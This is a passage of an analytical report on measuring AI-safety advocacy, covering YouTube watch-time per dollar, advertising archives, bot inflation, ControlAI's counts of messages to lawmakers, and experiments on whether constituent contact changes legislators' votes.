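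Miles replied with his own data, which put his channel's watch time at 46.4 million minutes, nearly 50% more than the estimate. He estimated that his many videos on *Computerphile*, a computer science channel, had brought another 97.3 million minutes. He put his total funding at about $300,000.

| Viewer minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted minutes per dollar (× 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million, Abramovitch's estimate | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
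| 46.4 million, Miles's channel data | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| 121.2 million, with *Computerphile* but without his earliest videos | $1 million | 121 | 1,455 |
| 143.7 million, with all his relevant *Computerphile* videos | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The last result is about 15 times the first, with the same weights. It is probably too high, because it leaves out Miles's unpaid time and *Computerphile*'s production spending. On the other hand, not all of his grant money went into videos. Changing the audience weight also has a large effect. If Miles had received an audience weight of 4, as the animation channel *Rational Animations* did, Abramovitch's original estimate would have been 126.

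Estimating watch time by multiplying public views by an assumed share watched has been less reliable since August 2026, because YouTube's public count now includes autoplays that stop after a second. Watch time from the creators' own accounts would be more reliable for future estimates.

Trazzi objected to how the estimate treated his TikTok clips. By his data, the clips had about 4.15 million viewer minutes. That is 160 minutes per dollar even with his time valued at $26,000, as Abramovitch thought it should be, compared with 18 in the published estimate. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for viewer minutes and received views. Trazzi said the request had come on the day of publication, when he was away from his computer. They also disagreed about the clips' overall quality weight, which Abramovitch had set at 0.1 and Trazzi thought should be about 1. The corrected figure would be 16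 adjusted minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's weight and about 160 with Trazzi's.

Miles's high audience weight is based on a small informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Four were acquaintances who worked in AI safety, and he met the rest at Mox and at a regular social event. He acknowledged that the survey had a San Francisco bias, but noted that three people had told him they worked in the field because of Miles. That is decent evidence about recruiting researchers, but a group that wants constituents to contact lawmakers would need quite different weights, perhaps favouring a retired voter in a marginal district over a computer science student who can't vote there.

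Several commenters doubted that a viewer's hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. One would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice but fairly confident he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour. That implies he valued a minute of the long video at no less than about 56 per cent of a minute of the short one, so he too departed from the formula, though not very far. When another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217 and Miles fell to 7.

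Spartz defended longer videos with evidence from the advertising market. He said short-form views earned between a tenth and a hundredth as much as long-form views, and that creators of short clips were famously bad at getting their audiences to buy things or join anything. This seems a reasonable argument for a group that wants volunteers, but it is weaker for one that wants millions of people to hear of a risk once, since sponsors mostly pay for sales.

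A more basic objection is that viewing time matters only if it leads to something else. One commenter compared measuring it to counting bed nets distributed instead of malaria cases prevented. Abramovitch agreed that the real aims were outcomes such as career changes, protests and letters to government, and planned to give more weight to reading, which takes more effort. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, offered changes of opinion as another measure. In its surveys, an average of 22 per cent of people changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing its media work, and the change persisted. Its estimate that it had persuaded 1.8 million people is much less reliable, because it relies mostly on newspaper circulation, which the founder thought might overstate the audience.

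A later project on Manifund proposed to test the viewer-minute measure at small watch parties in Berkeley, where raters would judge how accurate the messages were and how deeply viewers reflected on them. Viewers in Berkeley are unlikely to be typical, but the test would at least produce evidence about what people took from the videos.

Later figures from AI in Context provide a check on the estimate. The channel had released only one major video when Abramovitch and Chen wrote, and a team member warned them to expect regression to the mean. That video dramatised AI 2027, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. It cost about $160,000 and by December 2025 had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. The channel's second major video, on MechaHitler, cost about $174,000 and had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours. Before any weighting, the first video received 525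 viewer minutes per dollar and the second received 144.

80,000 Hours considered both videos good value but did not know how much an hour of viewing was worth. It thought the figure might be anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading its website. It also had no good data on who watched the videos or whether they changed what people did.

### Advertising archives and spending

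Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps advertisements about elections, politics and social issues in a public archive for seven years. The archive gives each advertisement's cost and impressions as ranges. If an advertisement is listed at $1,000 to $1,500 and 50,000 to 60,000 impressions, its cost per thousand impressions could be anywhere from $16.67 to $30. Meta also publishes more exact spending totals for each advertiser, but not matching impression totals.

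Some advertisements from AI safety groups may be missing from this record. Meta's list of social issues includes crime, immigration, security and foreign policy, but has no separate category for AI. Whether a warning about superintelligence counts as a social issue advertisement therefore depends on its wording and on whether the advertiser declares it. In the United States, an advertisement without the political label normally disappears from the archive once it stops running, and Meta never publishes its cost.

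Google's archive is narrower still, because in the United States it gives spending only for election advertisements, mainly those that feature a candidate, an officeholder, a party or a ballot measure. An advertisement that asked people to write to their representative about superintelligence, without naming anyone, might appear in the archive without its cost.

Both companies stopped carrying political advertising in the European Union in autumn 2025, as new EU rules on its transparency and targeting took effect. Meta's ban also covers advertising on social issues. The EU definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence legislation, so it would probably cover paid appeals to lobby for a ban on superintelligence. Nine of the 16 national chapters on PauseAI's website in March 2026 were in EU countries. These chapters may still be campaigning even if the archives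 show no recent political advertisements from them. The advertising ban does not apply in the UK, which helps ControlAI because about a quarter of its list subscribers live there.

ControlAI's summary of its results omits its advertising spending, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per thousand impressions or per sign-up. The group's totals of about 200 million impressions and 180,000 list subscribers work out to roughly 1,100 impressions per subscriber. At a hypothetical $10 per thousand impressions, each subscriber would have cost about $11. The actual cost could be very different, and some people must have joined without seeing an advertisement.

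PauseAI has a Google advertising grant of up to $10,000 a month, which it lists among its achievements without giving a date or any figures for impressions, clicks or sign-ups. Google's programme for non-profits provides free advertising on its search pages up to that limit, and no cash, so a group can hold the grant while using much less than the full amount. At $2 a click, long the programme's standard maximum bid, the full amount would buy 5,000 visits a month. Search advertisements reach people who are already looking for something related, so they are probably better at finding recruits than at spreading awareness.

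Prices are available for some other ways of reaching an audience, though they count different things.

| Method | Cost per thousand | What is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the AI 2027 video | $18 | Views, many of them several minutes long | 80,000 Hours |
| Making the MechaHitler video | $64 | Views, many of them several minutes long | 80,000 Hours |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | $30 | Views of about 15 seconds | Abramovitch and Chen |
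| Sponsoring a long YouTube video | $30–70 | Views of the whole video, not only the sponsored part | Spartz, commenting on Abramovitch and Chen |
| Super Bowl advertisement | $67 | People shown a 30-second spot | Abramovitch and Chen |
| PauseAI's Google advertisements | Unknown | Impressions | No figures in PauseAI's roadmap |
| ControlAI's advertisements | Unknown | Impressions | No spending in ControlAI's summary |

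At Spartz's rates, sponsoring the *SciShow* episode, which had 1.8 million views, would have cost between $54,000 and $126,000. ControlAI may have paid much more or less, since creators negotiate their own prices and usually agree on them before anyone knows how many people will watch.

AI in Context also provides the closest figure to a cost per sign-up. Its first video gained about 197,000 channel subscribers, at $0.81 each, and its second about 50,000, at $3.48 each. Email addresses would probably have cost more, because filling in a form takes more effort than clicking to follow a channel.

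A campaign can work out its cost per sign-up by tagging the links in its advertisements. The online campaigning organisation Ekō is seeking one million signatures for its declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026). The declaration's sharing link has tags that identify the campaign and mark visitors as coming from social media. If Ekō tags its paid links in the same way, it can divide the cost of each advertisement by the number of signatures the advertisement brought in. PauseAI and ControlAI could do the same and publish the results without revealing anything about individual supporters.

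### Automated accounts

Bots, or automated accounts, can inflate almost any of these counts, including followers and comments. Scripts can also add video views unless the platform detects and removes the fake views.

Bots that oppose AI regulation can also inflate a safety group's engagement figures. Wiblin (2026), of 80,000 Hours, says in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that someone is funding bot farms on X to make opposition to AI regulation look more popular than it is. He reports seeing the accounts every day when he posts, but acknowledges that nobody knows for certain who pays for them. If he is right, a PauseAI post could attract hundreds of hostile automated replies and be counted among the group's most engaging posts of the month.

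Wiblin proposes that ordinary people repeatedly state their real views in posts and replies. This is honest, and it would give journalists and officials a truer picture of opinion. It would also make post counts a poorer measure of the number of supporters, since fifty people posting twenty times each would produce a thousand posts.

One rough way for outsiders to spot inflated figures, suggested by Trazzi, is to compare likes with views. A podcast episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25 per cent, which he thought was 20 to 40 times too low for a video that found its audience without paid promotion. The AI 2027 video had about 363,000 likes on its 8.9 million views, or 4 per cent. A low ratio doesn't show whether the views came from bots or from real people who saw an advertisement and didn't like it.

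## Messages to lawmakers sent through online tools

ControlAI has published the most detailed figures on constituents' messages to lawmakers, including how many people wrote and how many messages they sent. Its supporters wrote through online forms, so the figures depend on what the forms record.

### How a contact tool works

A contact tool is a web form that finds a person's elected representatives and sends them a message. The user enters a name, address and email address. The software matches the postcode to a constituency or district, looks up who holds the seat, and fills in a template, which the user can usually edit before sending. The software then delivers the message and logs it. Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* works this way for people in the United States. It sends the message to the user's House member and both senators, and forwards any replies to the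 user.

In September 2026, the US environmental group Food & Water Watch put online *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a form for writing to lawmakers. The software inserts the lawmaker's title and the sender's name and address into a template that is otherwise the same for everyone. The template misspells the name of the AI company Anthropic twice. It also refers to something that happened "last week", which would be wrong in an unedited message sent a month later. An office that received fifty copies would easily recognize them as form letters.

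ControlAI's British tool began with a short email asking an MP to sign the group's campaign statement, which took less than a minute, according to ControlAI's *Take Action*. The American version sent a message to the user's senators. ControlAI later added phone calls and printed letters, which it mails itself, and *How You Can Help* puts the time needed at one to three minutes. For people elsewhere, *Write to your representative* offered a template to copy into their own email, so ControlAI would have no automatic record of those messages.

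A log entry is good evidence that somebody completed the form and that the software sent a message. It doesn't show that anyone in the lawmaker's office read it. Unless the software also records edits, the entry doesn't show whether the sender wrote any of the text or sent the template unchanged. A form can check that a postcode exists but not that the sender lives there, so the address is reliable only if the sender entered it truthfully.

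Some tools provide even weaker evidence that a user contacted a lawmaker. If a form opens a draft in the user's own email program, the log records only that the draft opened, and the user may have closed it without sending it. For phone calls, the organiser usually has to rely on callers to report that they got through.

### ControlAI's messages and senders

Between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the US and UK used ControlAI's tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages about the extinction risk from superintelligence, according to ControlAI. By June 2026, the group reported a total of more than 195,000 messages on the page about its American work.

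ControlAI's online tools have displayed running counts of people. The counter on *Write to your MP* stood at 150 in April 2025, and ControlAI had raised it to 3,000 by that September. Later counts appeared on ControlAI's forms for printed letters, *Mail your MP* and *Mail your Congress Members*.

| When the figure was online | Figure | What ControlAI says it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Over 150 people | Contacted their MP |
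| September 2025 | Over 3,000 people | Contacted their MP |
| December 2025 | Over 20,000 people | Contacted their lawmakers |
| March 2026, for the period to January | Over 30,000 people and 160,000 messages | Contacted lawmakers in the US and UK |
| April 2026 | Over 15,000 people | Contacted their representatives |
| June 2026 | Over 195,000 messages | Sent to elected officials by constituents |

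These figures don't form a single series. The number rose from 3,000 to 20,000 in the autumn of 2025, when the wording changed from "MP" to "lawmakers", which probably means that ControlAI had begun to include Americans. A running total can't fall, so the 15,000 on the April 2026 page is more likely an old number that nobody had updated than a count of Americans alone. Counting only Americans would leave about 15,000 of the 30,000 senders in the UK, where list subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 emails by May.

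ControlAI does not state whether all 195,000 messages came from Americans. The figure appears on a page about the United States, beside a count of briefings for members of Congress and their staff, which suggests that they did, but it also looks like a continuation of the earlier total for both countries. If it covers both countries, supporters sent about 35,000 messages between the end of January and June, or some 7,000 a month, compared with an average of 11,400 a month over the previous fourteen months. If it covers only Americans, they sent about 45,000 in that time, or 9,000 a month. Neither rate is implausible, so the pace does not show which reading is correct.

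The two readings put the size of the campaign within about 5 per cent of each other, because British emails are a small part of the total. Messages from other countries add some further uncertainty. ControlAI also offers its tool in Canada, and *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a guide for people in Germany and the European Union, sends readers in a hurry to ControlAI for a pre-written message.

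ControlAI says all 195,000 messages urged support for legislation to prohibit superintelligence. The early British emails made a milder request, asking MPs to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI now has British users call for a prohibition too. If the total includes the early emails, it overstates the number of messages that asked for a ban by at least a few per cent.

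On the front page of its newer website, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI said in August 2026 that it had helped "tens of thousands" of people contact their representatives and that UK lawmakers had received thousands of messages, but it did not update the 195,000 figure.

### Why there are five messages for every sender

Dividing 160,000 messages by 30,000 people gives 5.3 messages each. Most Americans have two senators and one member of the House, so one submission can produce three messages. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, sold a delivery service that used one name, street address, email address and zip code to send messages to all three. It advertised 613,916 messages delivered. At three messages per submission, that would be about 205,000 submissions, from fewer people if anyone used it more than once.

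Someone who uses ControlAI's tools to send both an email and a printed letter to three members of Congress would send six messages making the same point. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* can raise the number of messages per person further because it looks up state representatives as well as federal ones.

British users have only one MP each, so they lower the average. Suppose about 10,000 of the 160,000 messages were British. If each came from a different person, the remaining 20,000 senders, all American, sent an average of 7.5 messages each. If very few people sent the British messages, the American average was close to 5. Either way, a typical American sender seems to have used the form about twice, or once by email and once by post.

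But a small group of very active people can raise an average. ControlAI has some 2,000 supporters who have agreed to give five minutes a week. If each of them had sent 38 messages and the other 28,000 senders had sent three each, the total would be 160,000, and 7 per cent of the senders would have sent nearly half the messages. ControlAI could settle this by publishing the median number of messages per sender, or the number of people who wrote in more than one month.

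Each office receives only a small share of the total. If Americans sent 150,000 messages by January 2026, split evenly among their two senators and their House member, the average senator received about 1,000 over fourteen months and the average House member about 115, or roughly eight a month. The House figure may be lower still, because the early American tool sent messages only to senators. In the UK, 10,000 emails across 650 constituencies average about 15 per MP in total.

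### From list to email to signature in the UK

The only estimate of what the messages achieved is for the UK. lgonza and a co-author estimate that emails from ControlAI's British subscribers led roughly 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign the group's campaign statement.

| Stage | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK list subscribers | About 50,000 | |
| Emails sent | Over 10,000 | One for every five subscribers |
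| Signatures credited to the emails | About 5 to 10 | One for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails |

One signature therefore corresponds to between 5,000 and 10,000 subscribers. At one to three minutes an email, it also took about 17 to 100 hours of supporters' time. That seems a reasonable amount of time for a public commitment from a politician, particularly since no supporter gave more than a few minutes, but only if the emails caused the signature.

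The number of signatures is the weakest figure in the chain because it is an estimate with a twofold range, and it is so small that misjudging two or three politicians would change the result considerably. An MP who received a dozen emails may also have read about AI in the newspapers or heard from ControlAI's staff. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge more generally that they can't tell which supporters would have reached similar views without the campaign. Experiments would be needed to establish whether constituents' messages change what politicians do, which this chain can't show.

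The size of the British list is also an estimate, calculated as "about 25%" of "200,000 plus". This matters less, because the rate would still be close to one email for every five subscribers if the true share were 22 or 28 per cent.

The figures also cover different periods, since the list figure dates from around May 2026 and the emails and signatures accumulated over the preceding months. lgonza and the co-author say the emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025. ControlAI's list was presumably smaller then, so more than one in five subscribers must have been writing. The signature count could also miss later responses to these emails, since an MP who received one in April might sign in June.

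Some senders may also never have joined the mailing list, since ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* directs any member of the public who supports the campaign to contact their MP. lgonza and the co-author attribute the 10,000 emails to subscribers. If they used "subscribers" loosely for everyone who used the British tool, actual subscribers sent fewer than one email for every five people on the list. If they used it strictly, the chain leaves out any emails from non-subscribers. ControlAI could check how many senders were subscribers by matching the email addresses in its tool's log against its mailing list.

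Even at the upper estimate of ten signatures, emails would account for only 8 per cent of the 125 parliamentary signatures ControlAI had by 5 May 2026. But many of the 125 came from members of the House of Lords, whom a tool for writing to MPs doesn't reach, so the emails' share of the MPs who signed would be noticeably larger.

### How the rates compare with other advocacy email

VoterVoice, an American company, sells software for emailing supporters and putting them in touch with lawmakers. Its *Trends, Analysis, & Best Practices from 585 Million Advocacy Engagements* (2025) analyses emails from more than 2,000 organisations, including companies, trade associations and non-profits. In 2024, recipients opened 39.2 per cent of the emails, and 6.9 per cent of those who opened a request for action took the action. The unsubscribe rate was 0.1 per cent. In the first half of 2025, the open rate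 was 36.7 per cent and the action rate was 6.5 per cent.

VoterVoice calculates its 6.9 per cent action rate only from people who opened the email, whereas ControlAI's rate of around 2 per cent appears to cover everyone it emailed. Multiplying VoterVoice's action rate by its open rate makes the two figures roughly comparable.

| Emails | Open rate | Action rate among those who opened | Implied share of recipients who acted |
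|---|---|---|---|
| All VoterVoice clients, 2024 | 39.2% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| VoterVoice clients' requests for action, first half of 2025 | 33.9% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Ideological and single-issue groups, 2024 | 27.1% to 37.5% | 9.8% | 2.7% to 3.7% |
| ControlAI, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Around 2% |

The first row is slightly too high because it uses an open rate that includes newsletters, which people open more often than requests. The third row uses the open rates for December and January, the lowest and highest that VoterVoice gives for those groups that year. ControlAI's supporters respond at about the ordinary rate for advocacy email, and perhaps a little below the action rate for single-issue groups, which was 10.5 per cent in the first half of 2025.

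A 2 per cent response rate also helps to explain the British total of 10,000 emails to MPs. An appeal to 50,000 subscribers would produce about 1,000 emails, so ten such appeals would reach that total. At VoterVoice's unsubscribe rate, about 50 people would leave the list after each appeal. A group could accept that loss many times, although subscribers who stay on the list but stop reading may be a greater concern.

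VoterVoice has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells the software being measured, and its report includes advice from satisfied customers and links to its other products. At least one figure is also unreliable. VoterVoice reports that open rates recovered in early 2025 from 31.3 per cent in 2024, but its own monthly figures for 2024 never fall below 34.6 per cent. The benchmarks can show whether a group's response rate is ordinary or extraordinary, but they are not reliable enough to judge a difference of half a percentage point.

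More recent results are less encouraging. *Beyond the Send* (2026), a webinar by VoterVoice's parent company, FiscalNote, reported that clients sent 15 per cent more emails in 2025 than in 2024, but that open and action rates both fell. The presenters went on to promote VoterVoice features that they thought would help, but a company has little reason to invent falling results for its own customers. One presenter, the product manager Paul Ellender, warned that AI has made mass-produced text very easy to generate, and that messages from outside a lawmaker's district are unlikely to have much effect. Both points make a raw count of messages less informative than it once was.

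*The CTR for advocacy emails* (Gopalasamy, 2026), on the blog of the donation software company Fundraise Up, gives a click-through rate of 2.1 per cent, more than four times the rate for fundraising appeals. A click only brings someone to the form, so the share who send a message must be lower.

Supporters of VoterVoice's 2,000 client organisations sent 9.3 million messages to government representatives in 2024, an average of about 4,650 per organisation. ControlAI's 160,000 messages in fourteen months amount to about 137,000 a year, or about thirty times that average. Many VoterVoice clients are small or write to a single state legislature, so ControlAI's total would be less exceptional compared with that of a large national campaign.

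### Counts from other groups

The number of emails sent using PauseAI's email builder is hard to total. The builder assembles a draft from suggested passages, and the user replaces the placeholders and sends the message personally, so PauseAI has no record of it unless the sender reports back. If PauseAI's national chapters use the same builder, their emails go uncounted too. PauseAI encourages people to explain why they care and to read about the recipient first. An email written this way is probably better evidence of the sender's commitment than one sent through a one-minute form.

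PauseAI US runs workshops that teach Americans how to press their members of Congress for limits on AI. In an announcement for one workshop, the group argued that even a handful of letters can affect a congressional office, but it did not give the number of letters sent. Workshop attendance would not show this number, since some people will leave without writing and others will write several times. The Future of Life Institute advertises more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers beneath its contact form but gives no number of messages there.

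Two public counts come from outside the groups that campaign for a pause. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* reports the result of a coalition's campaign against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The 60,000 is a count of people, so it should be compared with ControlAI's 30,000 senders, not its 160,000 messages. The coalition's cause was also broader and attracted consumer and children's groups with little interest in extinction risk.

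Resistbot, a service that lets people contact officials by text message, hosts an open letter to the Senate titled *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* A user called Courtney created it on 10 September 2026, and it had 645 signers later that month. This count has a known starting date and is for a fixed text, unlike ControlAI's totals. If Resistbot delivers each letter to both of the signer's senators, the 645 signers could also be counted as 1,290 messages.

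Groups increasingly share tools and text, which makes it harder to tell which group a message should be credited to. In September 2026 ControlAI wrote the material for *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a script for phoning members of the House. The script is on 5 Calls, a website that many American campaigns use. The bill would require AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Because callers use 5 Calls' website, ControlAI's own log would not include their calls.

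## Experiments and surveys on whether constituent contact works

Two field experiments in American state legislatures found that contact from constituents changes how lawmakers vote. However, the bills they studied attracted far less attention than AI does now, and much of the evidence about Congress comes from surveys of congressional staff.

### How random assignment isolates the effect

People are more likely to write to a representative of their own party, and campaigners concentrate on lawmakers they hope to win over, so a legislator who receives fifty letters and then votes yes may have already planned to. Smith (2015), in *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying*, drew on his time in the Missouri Senate and found that constituent contacts seemed to have a substantial effect on policy outcomes, while campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect. But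 a popular bill tends to attract both letters and votes, even if the letters don't influence any legislator.

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random which legislators get messages from constituents. With enough legislators, those who get messages and those who don't will have a similar mix of party, ideology and prior opinion, so contact is the most likely explanation for any large difference in how they vote. If legislators who got messages persuade colleagues who did not, however, the effect would look smaller than it was.

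### New Hampshire and Michigan

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, published the first of the two experiments in 2009. He worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire and randomly divided 120 state legislators into a treatment group and a control group. The coalition's software directed supporters' emails only to the treatment group, according to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the American education campaign group 50CAN. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, as Bergan recalled in *Seeking Policy Impact?* (2023). The experiment covered fewer than a third of New Hampshire's more than 400 legislators.

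Very few emails produced this effect. *Writing your representatives*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the average at three per legislator, each of whom represents only about 3,000 people. The analysis describes most of the emails as probably form letters, although Bergan's paper did not specify. If so, a handful of form emails can matter in a legislature whose members receive few.

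The estimate is imprecise because it is based on 120 legislators. If half were in each group and the votes split about evenly, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 18 points either way, so an estimate of 20 points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from 2 to 38 points.

For the second experiment, Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole joined a 2011 campaign for a Michigan bill that would require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned all 148 state legislators to a control group or to a target of 22, 33 or 65 phone calls. Beforehand, they sorted the legislators by traits such as chamber, party, sponsorship of the bill and the partisan balance of the district, which made the groups more alike than chance alone would.

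A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. It immediately connected those who agreed, and it spread the calls evenly over two weeks. Bergan and Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2014) found that contact raised the probability of a legislator supporting the bill in the final vote by about 12 percentage points. If the four groups were the same size and four in five legislators voted yes, the margin of error before any adjustment would be about 15 points. Bergan and Cole adjusted for party and voting record, which should have narrowed that margin. *Writing your representatives* reports both experiments' results as statistically significant.

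Making more calls had no detectably greater effect than making fewer. Bergan (2015) suggested in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that a few calls may be enough because state legislators hear from constituents so rarely. But if the four groups were equal in size, each had only 37 legislators, too few to rule out a modest benefit from 65 calls over 22. No one tested a target of one or five calls.

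Bergan and Cole also tested whether the effect of calls varied with any of ten characteristics of legislators. Only party gave a significant result, and it was no longer significant once they corrected for the number of tests. Even if none of the characteristics mattered, ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time.

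### Related experiments and null results

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about a spending proposal and gave half the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators' votes followed local opinion closely. 50CAN reports that the correlation between local opinion and votes was close to zero among the other half. This suggests that legislators respond to contact partly because it informs them, and that they could respond just as readily to news that their voters oppose a bill.

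*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a less encouraging field experiment, in which most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion. A phone call may be harder to ignore than a poll result in an email, because the legislator's office has to answer the call.

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four field experiments with three professional lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect. The result is more relevant to ControlAI's staff briefings than to letters from voters. The lobbyists met each legislator only once or twice, so longer relationships might have produced a different result.

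Letters to government agencies may achieve less than letters to legislators. *Policy Influence*, a study of how US federal agencies make rules, found little evidence that public pressure campaigns make lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, but those members disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions.

### Whether an appeal creates new messages

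A large British experiment tested whether a campaign could get supporters to write in the first place. In 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second Brexit referendum, selected 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed one and emailed a random four-fifths of them, asking them to write to their MP. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, found that 3.4 per cent of those emailed wrote, against 0.1 per cent of the rest, although both groups could use the writing tool on the campaign's website.

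The appeal generated 3,344 extra emails to 346 MPs, or about ten each. The researchers found no sign that it had merely drawn people away from WriteToThem, the most popular British site for contacting MPs. ControlAI's appeals probably also produce messages that nobody would otherwise have sent. However, an MP might conclude that ten emails prompted by a campaign are weak evidence of spontaneous concern in a constituency. The experiment did not measure whether the MPs changed their votes.

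Frightening messages can also reduce action. According to 50CAN, a climate experiment on 101,451 people found that warnings about threats to health or food supplies made recipients more pro-environmental, but the groups that received them signed 13 and 15 per cent fewer petitions than the control group. Groups that warn of human extinction may face the same trade-off, and could test for it by sending a different appeal to half their mailing list.

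### From state bills to national AI policy

Bergan expected constituents' calls to have smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues. In Michigan, the media gave bullying little coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it. AI policy now gets heavy coverage, and AI companies lobby on it. A state bill also comes to a vote on a known date, whereas a member of Congress who agrees that superintelligence should be illegal may have no bill to vote for.

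The size of the constituency matters too. A US House district has about 760,000 people, so matching New Hampshire's rate of three emails per 3,000 people would take 760 emails to each House member. Michigan's lower target of 22 calls, for a state House district of about 90,000 people, would be equivalent to roughly 185 calls in a US House district. ControlAI's supporters probably sent the average House member no more than about 115 messages in fourteen months.

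Messages per resident may be the wrong measure, because staff see each message alongside the rest of their mail. *Writing your representatives* reports that members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013 and perhaps 3,000 now, but could not find a primary source for the later figure. At 3,000 a week, ControlAI's eight or so messages a month would be about one in every 1,600. If the same 115 messages arrived in a single week, they would make up nearly 4 per cent of the mail, and staff might well notice them.

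The author also built a model that scales the state results up by population and doubles the number of messages needed, because Congress gets more attention. It implies that about 19,000 messages would give a 1 per cent chance of changing the outcome of a vote in Congress. ControlAI's 160,000 messages would have had about an 8 per cent chance if they had all concerned one such vote. The model assumes that every message has the same effect, which is hard to reconcile with the Michigan result, where extra calls had no detectable additional effect. If the first few contacts have most of the effect, a group would do better to reach more offices before sending more messages to the same ones.

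ControlAI could run its own experiment in the UK by emailing supporters in a randomly chosen half of constituencies before the rest. If 600 MPs had not yet signed its statement and 2 per cent of them would sign during the test without the emails, ten extra signatures in the emailed half would be just about enough to distinguish from chance, but five would not. ControlAI's British emails have led to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures in total so far, so the test would need a stronger campaign.

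### What congressional staff report

The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, surveyed staff nine times and citizen advocates four times between 2004 and 2016. The surveys drew more than 1,200 responses in total, according to Roll Call's *Report Shows ‘Untapped Power’ of Constituent Advocacy* (2017). The Foundation's best-known question asks how much various approaches would influence a member of Congress who has not reached a firm decision. Its *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) reports the results of the 2010 survey, in which more than 250 staff took part.

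| Approach to the Washington office | Staff who thought it would have "some" or "a lot" of influence |
|---|---|
| Visit from constituents | 97% |
| Individual postal letters | 90% |
| Individual emails | 88% |
| Phone calls | 86% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 82% |
| Identical postal letters | 54% |
| Identical emails | 51% |
| Comments on social media | 42% |

The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) puts the figure for visits at 99 per cent in 2004 and 94 per cent in 2015. In 2010 it was 97 per cent, but only 46 per cent of staff chose "a lot", while 51 per cent chose "some". That breakdown comes from *We're Doing It Right!*, in which RESULTS, an American anti-poverty group, cites the survey in support of its own methods.

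Staff have reasons to overstate the influence of voters. Their employers depend on voters, and few staff would want to tell a researcher that a lobbyist counts for more than a constituent. They may also want less of the mail that is most tedious to process. One staffer quoted in a review for AI Safety Camp said that social media was a better way to reach the office, but that staff kept quiet about it because they feared getting too many messages. Staff also don't vote on legislation themselves, so they may remember a moving visit without knowing whether it changed their employer's mind.

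Experiments on access to Congress show how far staff's answers can differ from their behaviour. When 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff filled in a mock diary, constituents had a significant advantage in getting appointments, but groups that fund campaigns did not. In a later field experiment, an advocacy group requested real meetings with 191 congressional offices and described its members as either local constituents or local campaign donors. 50CAN reports that senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the members were described as donors, so constituents may get a meeting but with a more junior person.

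The gap between the ratings for individual and identical messages is more credible than the percentages, because the same people rated both and had the same reasons to flatter voters. Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* describes a similar ranking in state legislative offices, many of which discarded messages from people outside the district.

The Foundation argues that mass emails can support a decision a member has already made and sometimes draw attention to a neglected issue, but rarely change minds. In its article on why advocacy organisations favour ease and efficiency, it says one association's grassroots director replied, "Yeah … but my boss likes to see numbers," when shown the Foundation's evidence against form emails.

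### How many people contact Congress

In December 2025, the political scientist Michael Neblo gave Congress an estimate of how many Americans contact its members. About 22 per cent of the 1,001 US adults in his survey said they had done so in the past year. Neblo wrote in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025) that the true share was probably about one in seven, because people exaggerate their civic activity. With roughly 260 million US adults, those shares imply about 57 million and 37 million people.

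Even if all of ControlAI's 30,000 senders had been American and had written within a single year, they would have been fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who contact Congress. Still, 30,000 is a large number for a young campaign on one issue.

Neblo defines contact broadly. The Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability (2025), which he directs, asked the 219 people who had contacted Congress how they did so, allowing several answers. Half had sent an email, 25.7 per cent had signed a petition, 19.6 per cent had used a third-party platform such as an advocacy website, and 13.9 per cent had called the Washington office. With so few respondents, the platform figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the same share applies to the corrected total, about 7 million Americans use such platforms in a year, and ControlAI's senders are about one in 240 of them.

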